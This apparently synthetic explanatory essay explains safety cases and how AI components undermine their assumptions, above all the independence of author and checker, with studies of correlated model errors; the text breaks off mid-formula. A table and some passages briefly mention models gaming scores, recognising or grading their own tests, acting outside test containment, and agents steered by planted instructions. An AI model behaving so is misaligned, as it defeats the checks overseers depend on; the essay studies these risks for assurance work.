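# How AI components break the assumptions behind existing safety and quality arguments

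## What is an assurance argument, and what does it assume?

An assurance argument is a reasoned, checkable case that evidence supports a claim about a system, given stated assumptions. When the claim is about safety, engineers call the argument a safety case. Companies in defence, nuclear power and medicine write these arguments so that a regulator or customer can decide whether to rely on a system, sometimes before anyone has much experience of it in use. The arguments often depend on facts about people, such as who wrote the software, who checked it and who will stand beside the machine when it runs. AI models now do part of that work, and some products contain them, so it matters which of those facts an older argument assumed.

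*Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) dates the "structured safety case" to the 1970s, when safety cases first had to explain how the design, the checks and the tests combine to make a system safe. In the 1990s engineers began to organise this explanation around claims. *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, recommends that makers of infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and other fluids to a patient at a controlled rate, submit their safety information as a safety case.

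### The parts of an argument

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), the current edition of the international vocabulary standard 15026-1, defines an assurance argument as an artefact that "links tangible evidence and assumptions to provide a convincing and valid argument" for a claim in a given context.

A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of the system. The standard's full definition also requires a claim to specify limits on the property's value and on the uncertainty about it, the period it covers, and the conditions under which it applies. "The pump delivers within 5% of the set rate for its first five years, at room temperature" comes much closer to meeting this definition than "The pump is accurate."

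Evidence is the data that an argument refers to, such as test results, inspections, simulations and audits. An argument step, which the standard calls an inference, derives one claim from others. Adler and Kläs, two Fraunhofer researchers writing for KAN, the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, give the example of a product that is safe only if the electrical hazard is under control. That requires an undamaged power cable, which in turn requires adequate insulation. The last claim in the chain must be supported by a document or a test result rather than by another claim.

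Context is the setting in which the claim is supposed to hold. For a pump, the FDA wants the safety case to cover the intended users and the conditions of use, including any conditions the maker's advertising suggests.

An assumption is something the argument depends on but does not establish. In Adler and Kläs's account, a step may hold only if the user has experience, or if currents stay below a certain level. According to *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), the 2019 edition of the standard defined the artefact as including "explicit assumptions". The 2025 definition mentions assumptions but drops the word "explicit". The change may not have been intended to be significant, but the newer wording is more realistic because authors rarely make every assumption explicit.

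ISO/IEC/IEEE also separate validity from soundness. An argument is valid if true premises would guarantee a true conclusion, and sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. An assumption is a premise, so if an assumption was true last year and is false now, the argument is still valid but no longer sound, even though its text may not have changed.

Many arguments in practice are not even valid. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that the steps are often inductive: the lower claims strongly suggest the higher one but don't entail it. They want deductive steps wherever possible, so that doubts "have nowhere to hide". The usual way to make a step deductive is to add the missing premise, such as the claim that the list of hazards is complete, which someone must then defend.

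### How the two common notations record assumptions

Engineers usually draw these arguments as trees. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s, rectangles hold claims, parallelograms hold reasoning, circles hold references to evidence, and ovals marked with the letter A hold assumptions. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines an assumption as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". In the standard's example, the reasoning is that the designers have eliminated all hazards, and the attached assumption is that they found all the credible ones. An assumption applies to everything beneath the element it is attached to, so engineers write it only once.

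In the other notation, Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), an assumption is a kind of claim. *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) uses the word for any claim that an author asserts as true without justification. CAE authors also attach side claims to an argument step to state the conditions under which the step works. Bloomfield and Rushby draw side claims in the same shape as other claims, but in a different place and colour, and ask for evidence to support them. An author who has no evidence yet can leave a side claim that reads "something missing here" as a reminder.

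A GSN author can therefore state an assumption in an oval and do nothing further, while a CAE author who follows Bloomfield and Rushby must do more than state it. Neither notation has a place for an assumption that nobody has thought of.

### Reasons to doubt

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues give an example in *Defeater Cards* (2026). The makers of a small drone claim that it can fly safely in current wind conditions, and the defeater is that unexpected wind shear or turbulence may occur higher up. They also reviewed 46 papers and concluded that engineers still document defeaters in an ad hoc way. People who write safety cases for the most capable AI models use the term too. For example, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) works through a defeater to the evidence that monitoring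 detects every novel cyberattack within a day.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is evidence that contradicts the claim. An undercutting defeater weakens only the support for the claim, for instance because there was too little testing or because there is a gap between what was tested and what is claimed. (The Safety-Critical Systems Club uses the same two words differently, and admits that its own standard uses them inconsistently.) A lapsed assumption, one that held when the evidence was gathered but no longer does, normally undercuts, because it removes a reason for thinking the system is safe without showing that the system is dangerous.

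Bloomfield and Rushby's own example concerns a test oracle, which is the means by which testers judge whether an outcome was correct. A team has validated its oracle extensively, but against the previous version of the system. To weigh such evidence they compare how likely it would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false, using a measure due to Kemeny and Oppenheim:

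(P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c))

Here c is the claim, ¬c is its negation, e is the evidence, and P(e | c) is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true. A measure near 1 means that the evidence sharply separates the claim from its negation, and zero means that it does not separate them at all. If the requirements have changed a little since the previous version, the old validation would look the same whether or not the oracle handles the changed requirements, so P(e | c) equals P(e | ¬c) and the measure is zero. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that the evidence then has no value unless the team knows more about the oracle or the requirements. In most cases they advise against putting real numbers into the formula, since it is usually enough to ask whether the evidence separates the claim from its negation.

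A defeater does not necessarily invalidate the argument. Further analysis may show that the defeater is mistaken, or the engineers may change the system or the argument to remove it. Bloomfield and Rushby also allow some doubts to remain if someone has examined them and made a conscious decision about them.

### Evidence about the product and evidence about the process

Product evidence comes from tests, trials and measurements of the system itself. Process evidence concerns how people made and checked the system, including who reviewed what, which standard they followed and who signed off. Engineers disagree about which kind should count more. Joyce, Millet and colleagues (2024), in *CERN LHC Machine Protection Assurance Case Argument*, prefer arguments based on a technical understanding of how the design controls risk to arguments based on compliance with a standard. Wassyng, Maibaum and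 Lawford, in *On Software Certification*, think software certifiers should rely more on testing and measuring the product. They contrast software certifiers, who look mainly at the development process, with certifiers of baby walkers, who perform precisely defined tests on the walker itself and measure the outcomes.

One problem with process evidence is that the reasoning behind it often goes unstated. Rushby (2007), in *Scientific Certification*, complains that standards usually define only the evidence developers must produce and leave the goals and arguments implicit, so it is hard to tell whether a given piece of evidence meets the intent. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, see a large inductive gap between showing that developers followed a process and showing that the software has the integrity it needs, and they propose narrowing it with an explicit argument about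 the product.

The critics have a good case, but product evidence also depends on process. A test report describes the product, but its value depends on who wrote the tests, what they based them on, and whether the software tested was the software that shipped. A signed review record is less direct evidence, because it establishes only that a review took place. To conclude from it that the code is right, an argument must assume that the reviewer understood the code, had time to read it, and was not prone to the same mistake as the code's author.

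Authors tend to record assumptions about things they have seen vary, such as temperature, current or a user's training. They seldom have reason to record what has never varied. When every reviewer was a person, for example, every reviewer read at roughly human speed and had a somewhat different career from the author's, so nobody listed these as assumptions. ISO/IEC/IEEE use the term "basic assumption" for an assumption shared by the assurance cases of a whole field. They liken a collection of basic assumptions to the axioms of a formal system, but someone has to collect them first.

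Writers occasionally state their assumptions about how people behave. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's standard includes a hypothetical insulin pump, and one concern is that patients might modify the device so that it no longer matches its design documents. SCSC respond that the pump's own consistency checks would probably reveal tampering. They also assume that patients will act responsibly, because these patients are generally thought responsible and nobody has reported any tampering.

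### An invented example: the infusion pump

In an invented example, a manufacturer sells an infusion pump whose software stores a maximum dose for each drug and prevents the pump from exceeding it. The argument's top claim is that a dose-limit error will not reach a patient. The context is a hospital ward with adult patients and trained nurses. Suppose an engineer updating the software enters one drug's limit in milligrams instead of micrograms, making it a thousand times too high. The manufacturer relies on three checks to catch that error.

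A second engineer reviews every change to the dose-limit code. A separate tester, who did not write the code, writes and runs the tests. A nurse checks the dose at the bedside before starting the infusion. The argument step is that an error reaches a patient only if all three people miss it, and that at least one of them will catch it. This step depends on four assumptions.

| Check | Evidence on file | Kind of evidence | Assumption |
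|---|---|---|---|
| Second engineer's review | Signed review records | Process | Author and reviewer err independently |
| Second engineer's review | Signed review records | Process | The reviewer has time to read every change |
| Separate tester's tests | Test report | Product | The tests were not fitted to the code |
| Nurse's check of the dose | Ward procedure, training records | Process | The nurse can judge a dose unaided |

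These four assumptions all concern how people work. A real safety case would also need others, such as that the pump on the ward runs the same software the tester tested.

The author and reviewer err independently if the reviewer is no more likely than usual to make a mistake where the author has made one. If the reviewer misreads one unit in twenty, and does so independently, the reviewer catches nineteen in twenty of the author's unit errors. But if both took the drug's dosing from the same faulty data sheet, the reviewer may catch none, and the signature on the record will look the same. Rushby argues that people who combine different forms of evidence are usually relying, implicitly, on diverse methods failing independently, and that this belief deserves suspicion. Giving each of the pump argument's three checks a miss rate of one in ten, and multiplying to get one in a thousand, would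 require all three to fail independently of one another, which is a much larger assumption than the one in the table.

If a careful reading takes half an hour, a reviewer who receives six changes in a day needs three hours to read them. Sixty changes would take thirty hours, so the reviewer skims them but still signs off on each one.

Tests are fitted to the code when the tester takes the expected answers from the program's output instead of the requirements. The milligram slip then passes because the expected answers contain it too. Suppose tests written from the requirements pass 95% of the time when the dose code is right and 5% of the time when it is wrong. Bloomfield and Rushby's measure is then 0.9. If the tester has copied the program's outputs, wrong code passes as often as right code and the measure is zero, but the test report still shows a pass.

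The assumption about the nurse is that someone who knows the patient and the drug can see that a figure is wrong without a warning from the pump. There have long been reasons to doubt this. The FDA's list of causes of hazards in use includes warnings that appear so often that users ignore them, and dose limits that users must bypass so often that they stop heeding them. The manufacturer is also badly placed to establish what the nurse can do, because the hospital trains and supervises nurses. Adelard, a firm that makes software for drawing these arguments, notes that an explicit assumption can mark a matter like this as one that another party has to address.

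If one of the four turned out to be false, the top claim would not automatically fail. SCSC leaves it to expert judgement to decide how far a defeat spreads through an argument, and in one of its illustrations an argument that loses one of its three supports is weaker but still holds. For the pump, the effect would depend largely on which support was lost. Without the nurse's check, the review and the tests would still provide some evidence, but nobody would catch an error once the pump had reached the ward.

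## How can an argument fail when nobody has changed it?

An assurance argument can fail because something outside it changes. Engineers may move a system into conditions that the original evidence did not cover, or remove a safeguard that the argument implicitly depended on. Two well-documented accidents, neither involving AI, happened in these ways.

About 30 seconds after lift-off on 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket lost its guidance, veered off course and broke up. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) traced the fault to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. Its software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4. One routine converted a number related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, which cannot hold values above 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow. They protected four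 but left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%, reasoning that those three were physically limited or had a large safety margin. This was true of horizontal velocity on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the number overflowed and the unit shut itself down. The backup unit ran identical software and had shut down for the same reason a twentieth of a second earlier.

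The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987, and some of them died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) compares it with an earlier machine, the Therac-20, in which the computer merely added convenience to hardware that could work without it. The Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks, which stop the beam when the machine is set up wrongly. AECL reused some of the older software in the Therac-25 but decided not to duplicate all of the hardware protection. If an operator corrected a mistyped treatment mode within about eight seconds, the software could miss the correction and leave parts of the machine set for different modes. After two overdoses at a clinic in Texas, a physicist in Chicago found the same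 bug in the Therac-20, where it had only blown fuses.

In both cases the faulty code had been harmless in its earlier setting. Looking back after thirty years in *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) argues that software by itself is neither safe nor unsafe, because safety depends on the system around it. A record of safe use is therefore evidence about the software and its old surroundings together. Anyone who cites that record for a new system assumes that the differences between the two systems don't affect safety.

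### Why a lapse stays silent

Old evidence stays on file, and it usually remains an accurate record of what happened. The Ariane 5 teams originally planned to include the real inertial units in their simulations of the whole flight. In 1992 they decided to use software stand-ins, partly because they considered the units "fully qualified". The units had passed rigorous tests, but none of those tests used the Ariane 5 trajectory. Jaradat, Graydon and Bate (2014) describe the general problem in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*. Evidence may reflect old versions of the design or old assumptions about how people will use the system, and the effect of a change may not be obvious. Test reports have no expiry date, so someone has to think to check whether they still apply.

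Newly collected evidence can be misleading too. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) examines a healthcare practice's software platform. An operator without formal training in software engineering built the platform using AI coding agents, which are models that write and run code through software tools, and used other agents to review the work. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. A separate report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result. If ten of a hundred checks stop running and the other ninety pass, such a report gives a pass rate of 100%.

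The interface may also look the same after the change. Suppose the second engineer at the infusion pump manufacturer starts giving each code change to an AI model, and signs the review record whenever the model finds nothing wrong. The form has the same fields and signature as before, so an auditor who checks that every change has a signed review will find none missing. Similarly, someone who later reads a medical note may not know whether a doctor or an AI scribe wrote a given line. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports that 27 of these tools are in use in Britain's National Health Service and that none is regulated as a medical device.

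The loss of an assumption is also hard to notice if nobody wrote the assumption down. If the pump's safety case never stated that author and reviewer err independently, an engineer checking its list of assumptions has no reason to ask whether an AI author and an AI reviewer do. Writing an assumption down may not be enough. Several of the Ariane partners had agreed to leave the three variables unprotected, but the source code didn't justify the decision. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board concluded that the large amount of documentation had "essentially obscured" the assumption from outside reviewers. Leveson and Turner recommend recording the reasons for design decisions so that later engineers do not undo them by accident.

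Finally, the change may enter the company's books as a productivity tool. A manager who buys a coding assistant will probably compare its price with the hours it saves, and may see no reason to tell the people who maintain the safety case. Safety work itself is under similar pressure. *The Competence Shadow* (2026), a paper on AI assistance in safety engineering, describes company leaders who see AI speeding up other technical work and ask why safety engineering should be any different. Some vendors and consultants claim that their tools cut certification effort by 60 to 80 percent. Researchers may not fill the gap: *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) criticises the existing literature on coding assistants for its narrow focus on productivity metrics. (Papers do have an incentive to find gaps in earlier work.)

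### How much a passing test can lose

A simple calculation shows how the same test result can come to mean much less. The figures are invented. Suppose that a team is 80% confident that a program is correct before testing it. Correct programs pass the tests 99% of the time, and faulty ones pass 5% of the time. Writing c for "the program is correct" and e for "it passed", Bayes' rule gives the team's confidence after a pass:

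P(c | e) = P(c) P(e | c) / [P(c) P(e | c) + P(¬c) P(e | ¬c)]

= (0.8 × 0.99) / (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.05) = 0.792 / 0.802 ≈ 98.8%

Now suppose that an AI model writes both the programs and the tests. When it misunderstands a requirement, it often builds the same misunderstanding into both, so faulty programs now pass 50% of the time. If everything else stays the same, the calculation becomes:

(0.8 × 0.99) / (0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.50) = 0.792 / 0.892 ≈ 88.8%

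Out of a thousand programs, two hundred are faulty. Ten of those used to pass the tests, and now a hundred do. The chance that a passing program is faulty has therefore risen by roughly ten percentage points, from about 1 in 80 to 1 in 9.

The team's overall pass rate rises from 80.2% to 89.2% because more of the faulty programs pass. A manager who sees only this rate could reasonably conclude that the new tool has improved the code.

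The loss can be expressed as a drop in evidential weight, a measure that Bloomfield and Rushby trace to I. J. Good. It is the logarithm of P(e | c) / P(e | ¬c), where e is a pass and c is the claim that the program is correct. Here the ratio falls from 19.8 to 1.98, so a pass multiplies the odds of correctness by about 2 instead of about 20.

The AI model might also write better programs than people did, which would raise the team's starting confidence. To get back to 98.8% after a pass, the team would have to start at about 97.6%, so only about one program in forty could be faulty before testing. This is possible, but most of the team's confidence would then come from the quality of the model's code, while the safety case still attributes it to the tests.

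The pass rate of faulty programs is the hard number to obtain, because a team does not normally know which of its passing programs are faulty. It can estimate the rate by planting faults. The operator in Ferris and Bonilla's case study did something similar, recreating particular failures and confirming that the corresponding checks caught them. The estimate is reliable only if the planted faults resemble the real ones, and people tend to plant the kinds of fault they already know about.

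### Which assumptions AI tends to break

The assumptions most at risk fall into eight groups.

| Assumption | How AI tends to break it |
|---|---|
| Independence: one check failing makes it no likelier that another fails | The same model, or a similar one, does the work and checks it |
| A measure stands for a goal: a good score means a good result | A model optimised for the score raises it without improving the result |
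| Review capacity: reviewers have time to read what they approve | AI produces work faster than people can read it |
| Familiar error patterns: mistakes look like those reviewers know | AI makes mistakes that people rarely make, in fluent and tidy work |
| Stable human skill: people stay as competent as when someone assessed them | People who rely on AI get less practice at working without it |
| Stable data: inputs in use resemble those in validation | Patients, equipment or habits change, and the model's accuracy changes too |
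| Containment: a system under test cannot affect anything outside the test | An AI agent uses its tools or network access to act outside the test |
| The tested thing has no part in its own testing | A model recognises the test, or helps to write, run or grade it |

The groups overlap, and one purchase can affect several of them. If the pump manufacturer buys an assistant that writes dose-limit code and drafts the tests for that code, the tests become less independent of the code, the reviewer has more to read, and the engineers get less practice writing dose limits.

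Most of these assumptions can lapse without AI. Ariane 5's backup unit was not independent of the active one, and the rocket's trajectory gave the software data unlike any it had received on Ariane 4. On the Therac-25, the displayed dose was a proxy for the goal of delivering the prescribed dose. Leveson and Turner report that during the first Texas accident, the console showed 6 units delivered out of a prescribed 202, when the machine had delivered a massive overdose. The radiation had saturated the sensors, so they gave a low reading.

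The last two assumptions in the table differ from the others because older safety cases seldom needed to justify them. Engineers testing an inertial unit on a bench had no reason to worry that it would recognise the bench or alter the test results.

### Doesn't every change do this?

A sceptic could reply that all of this is ordinary engineering. New suppliers, staff reorganisations and hospital moves can make an assumption false, which is why methods for managing change exist. People have always relied on colleagues and contractors whose work they could not fully check. If AI is one more change and one more kind of delegate, it may not need a separate theory.

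The history of programming gives this objection some support. Ferris and Bonilla point out that checking every machine instruction by hand became less practical in the 1950s, when FORTRAN began translating programs into machine code automatically. Engineers could no longer assume human inspection, and researchers eventually developed other kinds of evidence, including standard test suites for compilers, the programs that do the translating, and proofs that a translation is correct. The examples they cite came ten years or more after FORTRAN. The comparison also has limits, as Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge. A compiler translates precise instructions, whereas a coding agent has to guess what a vague request means and may change its own tests.

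Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, gives a more direct answer to the sceptic. He is a security researcher, and he identifies four shifts that occur when AI agents read, write and approve software:

- **Pace:** agents produce code, tests and summaries faster than ordinary review can absorb them.
- **Authorship:** a change may pass through a person's request, a model, an editing tool and an automated pipeline, so it is harder to establish who made it and on what authority.
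- **Opacity:** a model's fluent explanation of its work may not match the process that produced the work, and people may accept the explanation in place of evidence.
- **Delegation:** agents have authority to act, for example by changing tests, blocking network traffic or revoking someone's access.

Dykstra argues that these shifts together undermine a basic assumption of software security, that people direct the analysis and the thing they are analysing takes no part in it. He also proposes ways to track assumptions and to test whether an organisation notices when one no longer holds.

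He then answers the point about colleagues by arguing that delegation to people works within institutions that took centuries to build. He names four differences between colleagues and agents. A colleague who approves a change can be questioned and punished, while nobody is responsible for an agent's approval unless the organisation assigns that responsibility. Meetings and audits have adapted to the speed at which people work. Outsiders can steer an agent by planting instructions in the documents it reads, which is easier than deceiving an employee. People signal the limits of their understanding by saying "I don't know" or hedging in ways their colleagues recognise, whereas current AI systems sound about equally fluent whether or not they have good grounds for what they say.

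This reply is broadly persuasive, but its point about responsibility is weak for regulated products, since the pump manufacturer must answer for its pump whichever tools its engineers used. Knowing whom to blame also does little to stop a wrong dose limit from reaching a ward. Dykstra makes a better point later in the paper, that a person can become a "liability sink", someone who formally approves the work and takes the blame without being able to judge it.

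He offers no measurements of pace, though there is some anecdotal support. In a study that Ferris and Bonilla cite, one developer reported that a week's code changes had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. But a company can decide to accept only as many changes as its reviewers can read. Its reason not to would be commercial rather than technical, because it would lose some of the speed it paid for.

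Dykstra gives the least support for the claim that AI systems' expressions of confidence are only weakly related to their reliability, citing a single 2023 paper by Turpin and colleagues. That paper is about whether models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers. A model could give misleading explanations and still be right about 90% of the time when it says it is 90% sure, so the paper doesn't settle whether the claim is true even of 2023 models.

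Dykstra's claim that outsiders can steer agents is better supported, because he cites research on the attacks themselves. Such steering requires an attacker, so it matters most for security. He also concedes that delegating to people has old problems, such as insider threats and groupthink. Much of the difference he describes between people and software comes from institutions that people have around them and software does not yet have. Organisations could narrow that gap by building some for software.

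Dykstra's four differences leave out one that may matter most to an argument that relies on several checks. Engineers with different careers tend to make somewhat different mistakes, but a second copy of the same model has had the same training and so may repeat the first copy's mistakes. Elsewhere in the paper, Dykstra says that two models sharing prompts, tools and data sources are not genuinely separate checks. Ferris and Bonilla acknowledge the same weakness in their case, because the agents that reviewed the healthcare platform came from the same model family as the agent that built it.

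## Are two checks still independent when AI does both?

When an assurance argument relies on two checks, the people writing it often multiply the failure rates. If an engineer's code has a flaw on 2.9% of tasks, and a reviewer misses 17% of flaws, then a flaw should get past both on about 0.5% of tasks. This is correct only if the checks are independent, and companies rarely measure whether they are. They usually keep the people who check the work separate from those who produce it, and treat that separation as a sign of independence.

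IEEE 1012, a standard for verifying and validating systems and software, recognises three kinds of independence. Checkers are technically independent if they took no part in development, managerially independent if they answer to a different organisation, and financially independent if the developers do not control their budget. Ghanem explains in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) that checking counts as independent verification and validation under the standard only if the organisation doing it has all three.

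These rules still protect a checker from pressure to approve. But Ghanem argues that they no longer indicate that two checkers will make independent errors, because two companies can meet all three conditions and still license the same model, with the same blind spots.

### What the multiplication leaves out

Eckhardt and Lee worked out the underlying mathematics in 1985, for several versions of one program written by separate teams. Ghanem adapts it to an author and a checker. Let x be a task, such as coding one drug's dose limit. Let b(x) be the probability that the author introduces a flaw on that task, and t(x) the probability that the checker misses the flaw if it is there. If the author's and checker's luck on a given task are unrelated, a flaw escapes on that task with probability b(x)t(x). Averaging over the tasks that come up in practice gives:

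P(escape) = E[b(x)t(x)] = E[b] E[t] + Cov(b, t)

Here E means the average over tasks. The second step uses only the definition of covariance, E[bt] − E[b]E[t]. The covariance is positive when the checker tends to do worst on the same tasks as the author. Anyone who multiplies the two average rates assumes the covariance is zero.

In an invented example, one task in ten is hard for both the author and the checker.

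| Tasks | Share of all tasks | b: author's chance of a flaw | t: checker's chance of missing it | b × t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 10% | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.160 |
| Other | 90% | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| Average | | 0.029 | 0.17 | 0.0169 |

Multiplying the averages gives 0.029 × 0.17, or 0.49%. The true figure is 1.69%, about 3.4 times as high. Out of 10,000 tasks, 169 flaws escape instead of the predicted 49, and 160 of them come from the hard tasks.

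Suppose the company now buys a checker that catches every error on the easier tasks but does no better than the old one on the hard tasks. The average miss rate falls from 17% to 8%, and the multiplied estimate falls by more than half, to 0.23%, but the true escape rate falls only from 1.69% to 1.60%.

Covariance can also be negative. A checker that misses 17% of flaws overall, but only 10% on the hard tasks, would let through 0.36%, less than independence predicts. Littlewood and Miller showed in 1989 that deliberately using different methods can in principle achieve this. But if the same difficulty makes both author and checker worse, the covariance cannot be negative. It is zero only in special cases, such as when the checker performs equally well on everything.

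The formula may be too optimistic for two AI agents, because their chance errors on a given task may also be correlated. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that an agent writing tests can inherit the builder's misunderstanding by reading the builder's code or rationale.

### A ratio that a company can measure

Ghanem's coincident-failure ratio compares the escapes that occur with the number that independence predicts:

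ρ = P(escape) / (P(flaw) × P(miss))

P(flaw) is how often the author's work contains a flaw, and P(miss) is how often the checker misses flaws that came from somewhere else. A ratio of 1 means the author and checker fail independently, and a ratio above 1 means they fail together more often than they would if they were independent. The ratio in the example is 3.4.

The ratio also equals the checker's miss rate on the author's flaws divided by its miss rate on other flaws. In the example, the checker misses 58% of the author's flaws, against 17% of flaws spread evenly over the tasks. The pump manufacturer could estimate the ratio by collecting known errors from its coding model, mixing them with errors from other sources, and giving both to the reviewer. Ghanem recommends a separate ratio for each kind of fault, since a reviewer might be independent of the author on memory errors but not on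 permission errors. He also recommends repeating the measurement whenever either model changes.

A high ratio can have more than one cause. If the planted errors are easier to spot than the author's real ones, any reviewer will have a ratio above 1, including a person who has never used the model. Running the same test on a human reviewer would help separate the two explanations.

Ghanem's own explanation is a "shared generative substrate", meaning the upstream dependencies that shape the errors of both author and checker. These include the training data, the ancestry of the model's weights, the training procedure, and the tools and prompts around the model. Switching to another vendor changes the training procedure and perhaps the ancestry, but vendors train on much of the same public code. He also includes the method of checking, and whether the checker compares the work with its own expectations,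 a written specification or the user's needs.

### From 27 programmers to 48 AI-written programs

Ghanem reports no experiment of his own. The most direct evidence comes from research on N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and a vote among the results decides the output. In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested its central assumption, that the versions fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students did not communicate with one another. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million random inputs. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and later analysis traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry.

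In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents and the original specification. They tried 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. On the million inputs that followed, 27 of these programs never failed, but at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number from their individual failure rates would be 115.36. The observed number is 29.20 standard deviations above that.

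The ratio of 3.7 between those two figures probably understates the problem. One very poor program failed on 10,469 inputs, so often that some of its failures would coincide with those of other programs by chance. Without it, the expected number of coincidences would fall to about 30, by a rough calculation from the published counts, but at least 419 of the observed ones would remain. Within a single language, the observed number was 17 to 155 times the expected number.

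Much of the overlap came from one mistake. The programs had to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points form a long, flat triangle, that circle can be far larger than necessary, so the program can wrongly conclude that the points do not fit. Switching to a different agent system did not reliably remove the mistake. In 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems, both programs sometimes failed, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

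The experiment used only one specification, and each combination produced only one program. The specification has also been public for decades, so the models may have seen solutions to it in training.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader study, covering twelve models, 224 programming-contest problems, five languages and three styles of prompt. It calculates how many failed tests two programs should share by chance. If each fails 5 of 20 tests, for example, the expected overlap is 5 × 5 / 20, or 1.25 tests. About 66% of the pairs shared significantly more failed tests than chance predicts on ordinary inputs, and 72% did on edge cases such as the largest permitted input.

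Counting shared failures may miss some of the dependence. Nogueira and colleagues inspected about 650 partly correct programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying fault. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignored how the grid's contents were arranged.

### How much voting recovers

Redundancy can still reduce failures even when they are correlated. When Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and took a majority vote, the average number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group. About 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

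The fall in the average is less impressive than it looks, because one very poor program accounts for more than half of the failures behind the 387.44 average. The other 47 programs average about 173 failures. Voting works well against a single bad program, but it cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share. The worst group of three still failed on 419 inputs.

Nogueira and colleagues found that voting among five programs raised average reliability (the proportion of problems solved completely) from 88% to 91%. If the programs had failed independently, it would have risen to roughly 95%. Voting therefore achieved 0.44 of the possible gain with five programs, and 0.43 with three. When all the programs came from one model, these figures fell to 0.24 and 0.27 respectively. Changing the prompt made little difference, so asking the same model to take a fresh approach is a poor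 substitute for using a different model.

No combination beat the best single model. The best pair solved 97% of problems, while the stronger of the two solved 98% alone. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same result outside programming, in a test of 15 models. A majority vote was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

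### Do better models make more similar mistakes?

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports that models' errors grow more alike as the models improve. If this trend holds, the assumption that two AI checks are independent will become less accurate with each upgrade. The paper's measure of similarity removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Two models that are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. If they instead match in this way on 91%, that is halfway from 82% to 100%, and a simple version of the measure gives 0.5. The full version also takes into account whether the wrong answers match and how much probability each model gave to every option.

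Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy on both multiple-choice benchmarks they used. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) independently found the same pattern in over 350 models. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Pairs of accurate models agreed more on their errors even after Kim and colleagues accounted for whether the models came from the same company or had similar characteristics.

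A faulty answer key could produce part of this effect, because it would mark accurate models wrong for giving the same correct answer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) includes a check for this in a different setting, where small models estimated unfamiliar quantities. About 5.5% of the answers looked suspect, and removing them changed the shared error very little.

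In programming, by contrast, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' errors overlapped less with those of other models, apparently because weaker models all made certain simple errors that the strongest avoided. One such error, using a method too slow for large inputs, appeared in 254 of the programs they examined, and four models wrote 209 of those. The results may differ because a multiple-choice question can offer every model the same tempting wrong answer, while a program can go wrong in many ways. The twelve models also did not include the largest systems of their time. It is therefore unclear whether the trend toward greater overlap holds for programming, or for the most capable models of late 2026.

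Even if errors become more alike, fewer flaws may escape. If the author's flaw rate and the checker's miss rate both halve, the coincident-failure ratio has to quadruple for as many flaws to get through as before. A pair of models can therefore become safer as they improve, even while a safety case that multiplies their failure rates becomes less accurate.

### Does it help to use a different model?

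The obvious remedy is to have one company's model check another's. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested it with 15 models judging whether claims were true. Their question was how often two models both accept a false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and r is the correlation between their errors, the answer is:

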